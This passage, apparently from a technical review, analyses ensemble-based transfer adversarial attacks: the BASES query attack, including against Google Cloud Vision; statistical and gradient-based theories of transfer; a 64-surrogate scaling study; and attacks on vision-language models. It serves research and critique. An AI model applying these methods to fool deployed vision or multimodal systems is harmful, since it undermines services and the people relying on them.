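A query attack that searches over pixels has to find a useful change among about 150,000 pixel values. With 20 surrogates, BASES searches over 20 weights, only 19 of which are free because they must sum to one. The surrogates' gradients then determine how the pixels change. Trying each weight in both directions takes 40 queries, which is within the limit of 50 per image that Cai and colleagues set.

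In exchange, the attacker must compute a new image locally for each query, which takes ten steps with 20 surrogate gradients each, or 200 gradients in total. The search is also limited to images that some weighting of the surrogates can produce, so extra queries won't help if none of these images fools the target.

### Results on ImageNet classifiers

The main experiments used 1,000 images, a bound of 16 and three targets: VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. The 20 surrogates came from many families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception, EfficientNet and MobileNet, and one was a vision transformer. Each target had at least one closely related surrogate. For DenseNet-121, these included DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201.

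The table compares BASES with a hybrid attack that starts from the same image, made by weighting the models equally. If that image fails, the hybrid switches to Square Attack for up to 500 queries, trying random square-shaped changes to the pixels and keeping those that help.

| Target | BASES, targeted success | Mean queries | Hybrid, targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 64.7% | 34.1 |
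| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 83.8% | 24.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 | 84.3% | 24.7 |

In non-targeted attacks, BASES succeeded more than 99% of the time with an average of one to two queries.

The query averages leave out the images on which the attack failed. On VGG-19, 4.1% of images failed, and at 50 queries each they would contribute about two queries to the mean. If the mean of 3.0 already included them, only about one query would remain per successful image, which is too few. Including the failures would raise the mean to about 4.9, which is still very small.

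Cai and colleagues report needing at least 30 times fewer queries than earlier methods. They mainly compared their method with four other attacks that use surrogates. P-RGF uses a surrogate to improve its estimate of the target's gradient, while ODS and GFCS use surrogates to choose which changes to try. TREMBA trains a network to generate adversarial changes and then searches over that network's inputs.

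Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES, though it uses only one per query. TREMBA used a generator that its own researchers had trained with four surrogates. When BASES also used four, it still did better than TREMBA with few queries, but TREMBA reached a higher success rate with more queries.

The largest gap was on TinyImageNet, a smaller photograph collection with 200 classes. Against one ResNeXt-101, BASES needed 2.0 queries on average and always produced the chosen label. The Simulator Attack, which trains a network to imitate unfamiliar targets, needed 2,558 queries and succeeded 84.9% of the time.

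### What the first query already achieves

The first query is an ordinary transfer attack, because the attacker has not yet seen any answer from the target. Its success rate shows how much the large ensemble achieves without a search.

| Attack | First query, equal weights | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, VGG-19 | 54% | 96% |
| Targeted, DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 99.4% |
| Non-targeted | over 94% | over 99% |

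The search matters a lot for targeted attacks and very little for non-targeted ones. On TinyImageNet, the non-targeted attacks had a 100% success rate with an average of 1.0 queries, so almost all of them succeeded before the search had changed the weights. The non-targeted results are therefore mostly evidence for using 20 surrogates.

The label the attacker wants also affects how hard the attack is. Cai and colleagues tested this with 100 images on DenseNet-121. When they chose the label that the target already ranked second, the attack took an average of 1.02 queries and always worked. When they chose the label that the target ranked last, it took an average of 2.20 queries and worked 97% of the time.

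Among the images that failed the first query and needed a search, BASES succeeded on about 91% for VGG-19 and about 98% for DenseNet-121. Square Attack succeeded on only 33.9% of the same DenseNet-121 images, even though it could use ten times as many queries.

It is less clear that better weights made the attacks on these images succeed. On VGG-19, the images that needed a search and then succeeded took about 5.6 queries on average, enough to try changing two or three of the 20 weights. Each weight started at 0.05 and each change was 0.005 before rescaling, so the final weights were usually still almost equal.

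Two further tests on VGG-19 make this more puzzling. Cai and colleagues found that shuffling the order of the surrogates made no difference, and that the attack was robust to step sizes from 0.001 to 0.02. If success depended on finding particular weights, the order should matter, because it determines which surrogates the search reaches in its first few queries.

Extra gradient steps could explain part of the gain. The printed algorithm appears to start each new image from an earlier altered one rather than the original photograph, so by the fifth query the image would have had about 30 gradient steps instead of ten. But extra steps didn't help the non-targeted attacks that Xiong and colleagues tested, so this explanation is also uncertain. Repeated attempts could help too, since a slightly different image may cross the boundary that the previous one just missed. Running BASES with the same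 number of steps and queries but with the weights fixed at 1/20 would show how much changing the weights contributes.

### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose models they could not inspect. Their non-targeted attack succeeded on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. Unlike the 2016 test on Clarifai.com, this attack used feedback from the service.

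The paper doesn't report how many images fooled Google's service on the first query, so we don't know how much the search contributed. Many images may have needed only one query even though the average was 2.9, since on VGG-19 more than half took one query and the average was still 3.0. But the average for Google's service is higher than in the non-targeted ImageNet tests, which suggests that the search, or at least the repeated attempts, mattered more against Google's service.

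Cai and colleagues published the images and the service's responses with their code, so others can check how they judged success. The 91% applies to the service as it was in 2022. The supplement also shows a few example images that fooled Google's object detector, but gives no success rate.

### What the target has to return

BASES needs a number from the target to decide which of two failed images was better. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on unseen image classifiers, sorts attacks by what the attacker needs to know. It places attacks that use queries to find ensemble weights among those that assume the attacker gets a score for every class and has surrogates trained on data like the target's. The ImageNet experiments meet both conditions.

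Commercial services usually return scores for only a few of the most likely labels. According to Suya and colleagues, Google's service chooses from tens of thousands of labels, so ordinary customers would have little use for a score for every one. A non-targeted attack can still work under this restriction, because the correct label normally starts near the top of the list and the attacker can watch its score fall.

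A targeted attack is harder. In the DenseNet-121 test, the chosen labels had an average starting probability of about nine in a million. A label that unlikely would not appear in a short list of top predictions. If it stays off the list after the first query, the attacker can't tell which of the next two images came closer to the chosen label.

If the target returns only a label, that label usually doesn't show which of the two images came closer to fooling it. Cai and colleagues therefore run the search against another model that does return scores, and save the images the search produces. They then submit these images to the target one at a time until one works. The target's answers no longer guide the search, so this is a transfer attack with several attempts.

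### Balancing the weights before the search

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) extended BASES to object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. Detectors have very different loss functions. In a targeted attack, the loss of one surrogate, YOLOv3, was nearly 60 times that of another, Faster R-CNN, so with equal weights the attack mostly fooled YOLOv3.

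Their remedy is to start with weights inversely proportional to the surrogates' losses, so that every surrogate contributes equally to the starting total. This needs no queries. A search can then adjust the weights one at a time, in a cycle, using the target's answers. The experiment tested the two parts separately and allowed the search up to five queries. The table gives the mean targeted success rate over five detectors that were not surrogates.

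| Weights | Bound of 10 | Bound of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, no search | 9.8% | 19.1% |
| Equal at first, then search | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Balanced, no search | 27.9% | 48.0% |
| Balanced at first, then search | 48.7% | 76.1% |

The second row is equivalent to BASES, according to the paper. Balancing did at least as well without querying the target, and the two together did much better than either alone. So a search that starts from equal weights may help partly by correcting an imbalance that the attacker could have measured on the surrogates.

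Balancing the losses probably matters less for ImageNet classifiers, whose losses are on more similar scales. The same study found that balancing had a smaller effect on models that label every pixel, because their losses were already similar. Adding surrogates can also reduce the need for a search. In the original BASES experiments on detectors, the goal was to make the target miss a stop sign. With two surrogates, the first query fooled the RetinaNet detector 27% of the time, and the search raised this to 81%. With five, the attack always succeeded, using 2.0 queries on average.

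### When the target is defended

Djilani and colleagues independently tested BASES with ten undefended surrogates and a bound of 4. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81.08% of images, but an adversarially trained one on only 2.83%. With settings under which BASES fooled the undefended network 99.56% of the time, doubling the queries raised its success on the adversarially trained network only from 13.76% to 14.05%.

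Robust surrogates improved its results on the most robust targets but cut its success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%. The search can't make up for a poor choice of surrogates because it can only reweight them.

Square Attack had done poorly on the DenseNet-121 failures, but it fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 16.05% of images, more than five times as often as BASES. It uses no surrogates, so it can find weaknesses in the target that no surrogate shares. Searching over 20 weights is efficient when the surrogates resemble the target, but when they don't, a slower search over the pixels can find images that no set of weights would produce.

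## A statistical theory of ensemble transfer and its test on 54 small models

BASES fails on a defended target when the surrogates share weaknesses that the target lacks. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem in which the surrogates and the target are drawn from one distribution of possible models. The attacker sees only the surrogates but wants an image that fools models across the whole distribution. The theory gives reasons to use more surrogates and more varied ones, but its guarantees are too loose to predict a success rate.

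### Transferability error

For an altered image x, let L_all(x) be the expected loss of a model drawn at random from the distribution, and L_ens(x) the mean loss of the N surrogates. The attacker would like the permitted image with the highest L_all, called x*. Since L_all is unknown, the attack raises L_ens instead and finds some image x. The transferability error is the loss the attacker misses out on:

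transferability error = L_all(x*) − L_all(x)

The error can't be negative, and it is zero if x is as good as x*. But an attack with a small error can still fail. If no permitted image does much harm to the average model, every permitted image has a small error, including those that fool no model.

The error is at most twice the largest gap between L_ens and L_all. To see this, add and subtract the ensemble's loss on both images:

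L_all(x*) − L_all(x) = [L_all(x*) − L_ens(x*)] + [L_ens(x*) − L_ens(x)] + [L_ens(x) − L_all(x)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because x has the highest ensemble loss of all permitted images, including x*. Each of the other brackets is at most G, the largest gap between the two losses on any permitted image. The error is therefore at most 2G.

For example, suppose only two images are permitted. The first has an ensemble loss of 1.6 and a loss over all models of 1.2, and the second has 1.5 and 1.7. The attack picks the first because its ensemble loss is higher, so the error is 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. The gaps between the two losses are 0.4 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, so the bound is twice the larger gap, or 0.8.

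The proof assumes that the attack finds the exact maximum of L_ens, which MI-FGSM does not. If the attack falls short of the maximum by s, the bound becomes 2G + s. Yao and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, but the proof works for either limit.

### Vulnerability and diversity

The next result splits the loss itself into two parts. Suppose there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and each model gives a single output f whose sign is its prediction. The loss is the squared error (f − y)², and m is the mean output over all models. Writing f − y as (f − m) + (m − y), squaring it and averaging over the models gives

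mean of (f − y)² = (m − y)² + mean of (f − m)².

The cross term disappears because the differences f − m average to zero. The first term is the loss of the averaged model, which Yao and colleagues call vulnerability, and the second is the variance of the outputs, which they call diversity.

Suppose three models give the outputs 0.2, −0.6 and −0.2 for an image whose true label is 1. Their squared-error losses are 0.64, 2.56 and 1.44, and the mean loss is 1.547. The mean output is −0.2, so the vulnerability is (−0.2 − 1)², or 1.44. The diversity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0) / 3, or 0.107. Vulnerability and diversity add up to the mean loss of 1.547.

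Since L_all(x*) is fixed, the transferability error falls whenever vulnerability or diversity rises and the other stays the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. This conclusion goes further than the algebra, because the variance in the theorem is over all possible models on one fixed image, and the attacker chooses only the surrogates. They also prove a version for the surrogates alone, but it decomposes L_ens, which the attacker can already compute. Neither version shows that replacing a surrogate with a more unusual one leads to a better image.

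A higher loss also does not always mean more errors. If all three models in the example gave −0.2, the mean loss would fall to 1.44, but all three would be wrong instead of two. Squared error penalises confidence in the right answer. Outputs of 3 and −1 both have a loss of 4 when the label is 1, though the first model is right. Their mean is 1, so the whole loss counts as diversity in the split.

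For cross-entropy, the loss most attacks use, Yao and colleagues base the split on the normalised geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, which equal-weight averaging of their logits produces. Vulnerability is then J_logit, and diversity, the surrogates' disagreement, is the gap between J_loss and J_logit.

An attack that averages losses can therefore gain by raising either term, while one that averages logits gains only by raising vulnerability. Logit averaging still did better in both direct comparisons that used non-targeted attacks and cross-entropy loss. Varied surrogates may well help, but these results give no reason to look for an image on which the surrogates disagree.

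The theory's main results are about loss averaging with equal weights. The first bound extends to logit averaging with one extra term, although the paper doesn't show this. The image now maximizes J_logit, so its average loss falls below that of x* by at most the surrogates' disagreement on x*. The transferability error is then at most 2G plus that disagreement.

### What makes the gap small

The attacker can't measure G, since it depends on models they have never seen. Yao and colleagues therefore bound the error using three properties of the ensemble: the number of surrogates N, their complexity R and their dependence H. If the loss always lies between 0 and β, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

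error ≤ 4R + β · √( (36/N) · ln(4√2 · √H / δ) ).

This is the theorem with its one free parameter set to 2, as in the paper's examples.

R is a form of Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily something can fit random noise. A coin toss labels each surrogate heads or tails. An input's score is its total loss on the heads surrogates minus its total loss on the tails ones, all divided by N. R is the highest score any input can reach for a given set of tosses, averaged over all possible sets of tosses.

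Suppose there are two surrogates with losses between 0 and 1. If there is an input for every combination of losses, the best score is 1 for two heads, 0.5 for one head and 0 for none, so R is 0.5. If the surrogates always have the same loss, the best score for one head falls to 0, and R is only 0.25. When R is high, for almost any group of surrogates, some image fools that group but not the rest, so fooling one group is weak evidence that an image will fool other models.

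For fully connected networks with l layers, the paper proves that

R ≤ (√(2 l ln 2) + 1) · B · T / √N.

B is the maximum length of an input. T is the product of each layer's largest weight norm among the surrogates, so one surrogate with very large weights can loosen the bound for the whole ensemble. Using four times as many surrogates halves the bound if B and T stay the same. Shrinking the weights by 10% in each of five layers reduces it by 41%.

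H measures how far the surrogates' joint distribution is from what it would be if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows with dependence. Classifiers trained on similar photographs are rarely independent, because they tend to make errors on the same images. Yao and colleagues use a recent mathematical result that allows for this dependence, but the resulting bound is looser.

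The paper's worked example of dependence is mistaken. It assumes that a core group of models matters and that the others are random copies of them, and it concludes that the second term of the bound shrinks to zero if the core grows slowly enough. But a thousand copies of one network have a core of one, and an attacker learns no more from them than from one copy. If each model has t possible parameter settings, N exact copies give H = t^(N−1), so the term doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem itself handles this case correctly.

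The guarantee is also far too weak for ensembles of a realistic size. With 18 independent surrogates, a loss capped at 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 3.1, although the error can't exceed 1. The best choice of the free parameter only reduces this to about 2.3. With the parameter at 2, the attacker would need 171 independent surrogates to bring the term below 1, and the complexity term would still have to be added.

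The theory can only suggest directions for improvement, namely using more surrogates, making them less dependent on each other, and simplifying them if they overfit. These changes may not help, because lowering an upper bound on the error need not lower the error itself. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations can also conflict, since simple networks may have less room to differ from each other.

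They reach similar advice from a second bound, on the average difference between the loss on the surrogates and on new models. One term measures how much information the image carries about the particular surrogates. An image that carries a lot is probably exploiting their quirks. Another term is determined only by how dependent the surrogates are on each other. It is not divided by N, so adding equally dependent surrogates does not reduce it.

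### Fifty-four small networks against a ResNet-18

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and small convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained these six designs with every combination of three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. This gave 54 networks for each of three datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

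The researchers first tracked the attack, MI-FGSM with cross-entropy, over 20 steps, recording the success rate, the squared error and the variance of the outputs. Success and squared error rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising for the fully connected networks, while for the convolutional ones it fell under weak weight decay and rose under stronger decay.

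They then increased the number of surrogates, up to 18 in one attack. Success rose with the number of models on every dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, vulnerability and diversity rose too. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was about 100 times smaller than vulnerability, so the drop made little difference to the total.

The split holds for any set of numbers, so these experiments can't confirm it. They do measure its two parts, and diversity accounts for very little of the loss. Varied surrogates could still help by leading the attack to a different image, but that benefit would appear mostly in the vulnerability term on new models.

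The increase in success also depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the models. They added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards, so the later surrogates more closely resembled the ResNet-18, which is convolutional. Adding the networks in random order would separate the effect of this resemblance from that of the number of models.

### Does simplifying the surrogates help?

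The advice about complexity received mixed support. In one test, Yao and colleagues capped the length of each weight vector and measured accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The mean over six designs was 92.05% with a cap of 0.1, 77.85% with a cap of 1 and 80.45% with a cap of 5. A moderate cap made the attack slightly stronger than a loose one did, but a very tight cap made it much weaker. Almost all the variation came from the fully connected designs, since accuracy stayed above 95% for the convolutional ones at every cap.

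On CIFAR-100, success, loss and variance were all higher with weaker weight decay. Taken alone, the paper's advice to use simpler surrogates would suggest the opposite, but the paper gives that advice only for surrogates that overfit.

The last test used ImageNet, with a VGG-16, an Inception v3 and a Visformer as surrogates. Fine-tuning them with a loss that favours sparse outputs reduced the norm of their weights. The table gives mean success rates on the five target designs not used as surrogates: ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and three transformers. SIA is an attack that transforms the image before computing each gradient.

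| Attack | Original surrogates | Simplified surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| SVRE | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| SIA | 91.9% | 93.2% |

Simplifying the surrogates raised the means by one to two percentage points, while switching from MI-FGSM to SIA raised them by over 30. It is also unclear whether the smaller weights caused the gain, because the fine-tuning changed the surrogates' outputs too. Inception v3's weight norm fell by only 1.4%.

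### When the target comes from somewhere else

The main theorem assumes that the surrogates and the target share one parameter space, which strictly means one architecture. The ResNet-18 test breaks this assumption, so Yao and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing the distribution over parameters with a distribution over models, such as all models with a low error rate on ordinary images. The bound keeps the same form, and the proof hardly changes.

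This extension allows different architectures, but the surrogates still have to be representative of the models the target is drawn from. Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers can both have low error rates on ordinary images. An attacker who collects only ordinary classifiers has a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't correct the bias. This fits the poor results of BASES when it used undefended surrogates to attack an adversarially trained target.

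The theorem also requires a bounded loss, and ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded. An attacker could cap the loss, but that would change which image counts as best.

### Theories based on gradients and smoothness

Other theories ask what one surrogate must have in common with one target. *TRS* answers in terms of the angle between their loss gradients and their smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the image a distance d changes its loss gradient by at most βd, so a smaller β means a smoother model. (This β is unrelated to the cap on the loss above.)

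A targeted attack has to lower both models' losses for the chosen label. If their gradients are perpendicular, the best compromise direction is 45 degrees from each, so a step has at most 71% of its full effect on at least one of them. The gradients may change along the way, and smoothness limits by how much. For a change of Euclidean length at most ε, the paper proves that

chance of transfer ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ),

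provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' mean losses on ordinary images, ℓ is the lowest loss either model gives the chosen label before the attack, B is the largest length of a gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients.

Suppose ξ₁ and ξ₂ are 0.1, ℓ is 6, εB is 2 and βε² is 0.5. The chance of transfer is then at most 13% if the gradients can be identical (S = 1) and 10% if they are always perpendicular (S = 0). For rougher models with βε² = 1.5, the limits rise to 40% and 18%. Perpendicular gradients therefore offer a much stronger guarantee when the models are smooth.

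*TRS* uses this to train ensembles that resist attack, and shows that making gradients perpendicular does little on its own. On MNIST, a many-step attack with full access to the models could change each pixel by up to about 25 of 255 levels. It reduced an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients to 0.0% accuracy, while an ensemble also trained for smoothness kept 93.0%. However, smoothness also makes each network harder to fool directly, so the difference isn't all due to reduced transfer.

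Another lemma in *TRS* doesn't use gradients. If two models each err on at most 5% of ordinary images, they give different labels to at most 10% + ρ of the adversarial images, where ρ is an upper bound on the distance between the distributions of adversarial and ordinary images. This bound is weak for successful attacks. If the adversarial images fool the first model 90% of the time, ρ must be at least 85%, so the bound on disagreement is at least 95%.

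*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports the link between similarity and transfer from the defender's side. It proves that transfer between two linear models depends directly on how similar they are. It also searches a Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy, for the model that best withstands images built to fool the most accurate one. As the attack grew stronger, the model that withstood it best was less similar to the most accurate model.

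The comparison between transfer and generalisation is also limited because a method that helps a model generalise can make it a worse surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* tested surrogates trained with mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images and often make a classifier more accurate. With a bound of 16, attacks built on a normally trained surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 92.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for mixup and 63.3% for CutMix. At a higher setting of each technique, success fell to 49.9% for mixup and 29.4% for CutMix.

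*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that random resizing improves transfer from ordinary surrogates but often reduces it from adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training's trade-off between smoothness and similarity may explain this difference. Adversarially trained surrogates are already smooth, so they have less to gain from the extra variation and may lose some of their similarity to the target.

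### Theories based on flatness

Flatness describes the loss around the altered image, whereas smoothness describes the whole model. Suppose the target's loss surface is roughly the surrogate's, shifted by a distance of 2. If the surrogate's loss at distance d from one altered image is 5 − d², the target's loss at that image is only 1. If a second image has a lower but flatter peak of 4 − 0.1d², the target's loss is 3.6. An attack that seeks the highest loss on the surrogate would choose the first image, which transfers worse.

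At first, the evidence for this idea was mainly experimental. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that flatter maxima improved transfer but had no theoretical explanation for the link. Chen and colleagues partly explained it with the approximation behind CWA. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* proves a bound that combines flatness with the discrepancy between the surrogate and the target. In the example, this discrepancy corresponds to the size of the shift, so a flat peak helps only if it is wide enough to cover the shift.

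The kind of flatness may matter too. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* looks for images around which both the loss and its gradient stay stable. With averaged logits, its attack did better than the other gradient-based methods on all six pairs of surrogates tested.

### Why researchers disagree about diversity

Yao and colleagues agree with Tang and colleagues that surrogates should be diverse, but they also see merit in SVRE and AdaEA, which reduce differences between gradients. They explain the conflict as a trade-off, saying the two methods give up some diversity for more vulnerability.

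Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of diversity. In the new theory, it means variation in the models' outputs on one image, while *TRS* measures the angle between gradients. Yao and colleagues suggest that models with very different outputs probably have different gradients as well, but leave this for later research. A two-class network and a copy with doubled logits are a counterexample, since their outputs differ but their gradients point the same way. The reverse can fail too, since Liu and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients in networks whose decision boundaries lined up closely.

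The effect of gradient similarity also depends on which models are being compared. The bounds in *TRS* show that similarity between a surrogate and its target helps the attacker, although Yao and colleagues describe the paper as showing that less similar gradients improve transfer. Differences among the surrogates can also help, because averaging cancels the quirks they don't share. An attacker can therefore want surrogates that differ from each other but each have something in common with the target.

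An attack can choose varied surrogates and then reduce the conflicts between their gradients, since these are separate steps. The evidence for choosing varied surrogates is more consistent. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, mixing model families helped and so did SVRE, but in Yao's ImageNet test SVRE did 2 points worse than plain MI-FGSM. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues finds that attacks tend to transfer better when they combine varied surrogates with a search for favourable regions of the loss. It also suggests making several variants of a few base networks when training many different ones would take too much compute.

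## Ensembles of dozens of models and multimodal targets

The theory by Yao and colleagues implies that more surrogates are better, but they tested it with at most 18 small networks. A study first released in 2024 and revised in 2025 used up to 64 full-sized ImageNet classifiers and found that the targeted success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the ensemble doubled in size. The researchers then attacked models that describe images in words, including commercial ones. Success rates on these models depend heavily on how success is defined.

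### The 64-model study

The surrogates came from public collections and ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to vision transformers. The appendix lists 26 families of uneven size, with eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets. It lists only ordinary classifiers, although the main text includes two adversarially trained models among the 64.

The seven held-out targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The researchers chose designs missing from the ensemble, though ResNeXt is closely related to its five ResNets. They took 100 photographs from the 2017 contest's dataset and tried to get each one classified as a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird. The perturbation bound was 8, half the usual value, and each attack took 40 steps.

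The attack combined CWA, which takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, with SSA, which computes gradients on copies of the image with altered frequencies. The researchers picked surrogates at random to form ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 models.

### A constant gain per doubling

They summarised the results with a fitted rule:

success rate = α · log T + C

T is the number of surrogates. If the logarithm has base 2, C is the success rate with one surrogate and α is the gain from each doubling. Suppose C is 5% and α is 12 percentage points. Two surrogates then give 17%, four give 29% and 64 give 77%. The first 12-point gain requires one extra surrogate, while the last, from 65% to 77%, requires 32.

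The same line predicts a success rate of 89% with 128 surrogates and 101% with 256, so the trend must flatten before 256. The researchers accept this and apply the rule only below a ceiling. Near 100%, almost every image already fools the target, so a further fall in the target's loss can't add many successes.

They also report that, for a given label, α depends only on the target's architecture, while C also depends on the attack's settings. The evidence is fairly thin, since they show fitted lines for only four of the seven targets. If each success rate comes from 100 photographs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and it is hard to tell a straight line from a gentle S-curve with seven such measurements.

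Results varied a lot between small ensembles, which the researchers attribute to the choice of models. Results for larger ensembles were more stable, partly because larger groups drawn from the same pool tend to share more models. Two random groups of 32 from a pool of 64 have 16 models in common on average, and there is only one possible group of 64.

A more serious problem is that CWA makes one small update per surrogate within each step. Over 40 steps, an attack makes 40 of these updates with one surrogate and 2,560 with 64. The curve therefore reflects both more models and more updates. Visiting four surrogates 16 times each per step would help to separate the two effects. Xiong and colleagues found that extra steps didn't help plain MI-FGSM, so the number of models probably does matter, but that result was for a different attack.

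### A convergence theorem with a very large constant

The study also gives a theorem to explain why larger ensembles should help. Let L(x) be the expected loss for the chosen label when a model is drawn at random from some population. A targeted attacker wants the image x* with the lowest L, but can only find the image x̂ with the lowest mean loss on T surrogates. The difference L(x̂) − L(x*) is the targeted version of Yao's transferability error.

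The argument has two steps. The surrogates' random differences tilt their mean loss slightly, which moves its lowest point away from x* by a distance that shrinks as 1/√T. Near a minimum, loss rises with the square of the distance, so the extra loss shrinks as 1/T. More precisely, for cross-entropy, the theorem states that as T grows

2T · ( L(x̂) − L(x*) )

approaches a chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom, where D is the number of pixel values. The mean of that distribution is D, so the expected extra loss is about D/2T.

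For a 224 by 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, the term D/2T is 150,528/128, or 1,176. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels has a loss of 6.9, so the formula gives no usable prediction for an ensemble of 64. Bringing the term below 1 would take more than 75,000 surrogates.

Part of the problem is the assumption that the gradient is zero at the best image. Under a perturbation bound, many pixels end up at the edge of their permitted range, where moving them further may still reduce the loss.

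The chi-square form also requires the covariance of the surrogates' gradients to equal the matrix of second derivatives of L. This holds in standard maximum-likelihood problems, where the data come from the model being fitted, but there is no obvious reason for it to hold across a collection of classifiers.

Without that equality, the size of the extra loss depends on a kind of effective number of directions in which the surrogates disagree, weighted by how sharply the loss curves in each, rather than on D, the number of pixel values. If that effective number were 13 instead of 150,528, the extra loss with 64 surrogates would be about 0.1. The theorem might then be useful, but someone would have to measure the number first.

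Even with a smaller constant, the theorem wouldn't produce the fitted rule, in which every doubling of the number of surrogates brings the same gain. Under the theorem, each doubling halves the remaining extra loss. If that loss is 3.2 with one surrogate, adding a second removes 1.6, while going from 32 to 64 removes only 0.05.

The paper describes the target's loss as falling exponentially with ensemble size, but it also notes that the loss curves mirror the success curves, which rise by a constant amount each time the ensemble doubles in size. If so, the loss falls logarithmically, which is far slower.

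The researchers point out that their surrogates and targets are not independent draws from one population. They treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, but not as directly connected to the measured success rates.

### When the surrogates' gradients conflict

The revised version attributes the steady improvement partly to optimisers that resolve conflict between the surrogates' gradients. Some conflict is unavoidable in a large ensemble because different classifiers have nearly perpendicular gradients, whose average gets shorter as more classifiers are added.

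The size of this effect can be calculated in a simple case where all the gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.02, including each surrogate's with the target's. The average of T surrogate gradients then has length √((1 + 0.02(T − 1))/T), which is also its cosine with each surrogate's gradient. Its cosine with the unseen target's gradient is 0.02 divided by that length.

| Surrogates | Length of the average, and its cosine with each surrogate | Cosine with the unseen target |
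|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.106 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.141 |

The shrinking length of the average gradient doesn't directly harm MI-FGSM, which divides the average by its norm and then keeps only the signs. But a step of a given length along the average of 64 gradients has less than a fifth of the effect on each surrogate that it would have along that surrogate's own gradient. With a fixed number of steps and a tight perturbation bound, the attack may therefore underfit, never pushing the surrogates all the way to the chosen label, whereas an attack on a single surrogate overfits.

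The same averaging raises the unseen target's cosine with the attack's direction about fivefold, from 0.020 to 0.106. With an unlimited ensemble, the target would respond as strongly as any surrogate, and the gradient would retain nothing specific to the surrogates.

The example also suggests one reason a straight line could fit reasonably well over a limited range. For 8, 16, 32 and 64 surrogates, the cosine with the target is 0.053, 0.070, 0.089 and 0.106, so each doubling adds 0.017 to 0.019. Further doublings add less and less. But the example only describes slopes at one image, and real attacks follow curved surfaces.

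CWA is one of the optimisers that reduce this conflict. The classifier experiments used it throughout and never averaged the logits, so they can't show whether logit averaging with 64 models would follow the same rule.

### Defended targets

The two versions of the study differ on defended models. In the first, larger ensembles didn't increase success against adversarially trained targets. The researchers compared saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a model's loss, and found that adversarially trained and ordinary models responded to completely different parts of the image. They concluded that the rule holds only when surrogates and targets come from the same population.

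The revised version lists state-of-the-art defences among the targets on which the rule does hold. Both findings could be right, because "defence" covers different things. The classifier behind a denoiser or purifier may be an ordinary one that, unlike an adversarially trained network, shares the surrogates' weaknesses. Better optimisation might also explain some of the change.

An attack can improve with a larger ensemble and still be weak against a defence. A rule of this form can hold with a small α, and an attack that gains two points each time the number of surrogates doubles would gain only 12 points between one surrogate and 64.

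### Open models that describe images

Multimodal models accept both images and text. Vision-language models, the type relevant here, answer questions about an image or describe it in sentences. Unlike ImageNet classifiers, they have no fixed list of 1,000 labels, and their internal design is quite different.

The researchers asked three open vision-language models (LLaVA-v1.5-7b, DeepSeek-VL-7b and Phi-3-vision) to describe the images they had built against classifiers. The attack succeeded if a GPT-4 model judged that the description said the target object was present and did not mention noise, poor quality or signs of editing.

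Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but less regularly. Small ensembles worked about equally well against all three models, but doubling the number of surrogates raised success by considerably different amounts for each. "Cat" was generally an easier target label than "deer". Phi-3-vision was the hardest to fool, which the researchers contrast with the common view that more parameters make a model more robust.

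They also conclude that vision-language models are more robust than classifiers. The lower success rates are consistent with this, but some of the gap may come from a stricter definition of success. An otherwise successful attack on a vision-language model counted as a failure if the model described the photograph as noisy, which a classifier can't do.

### From logits to embeddings

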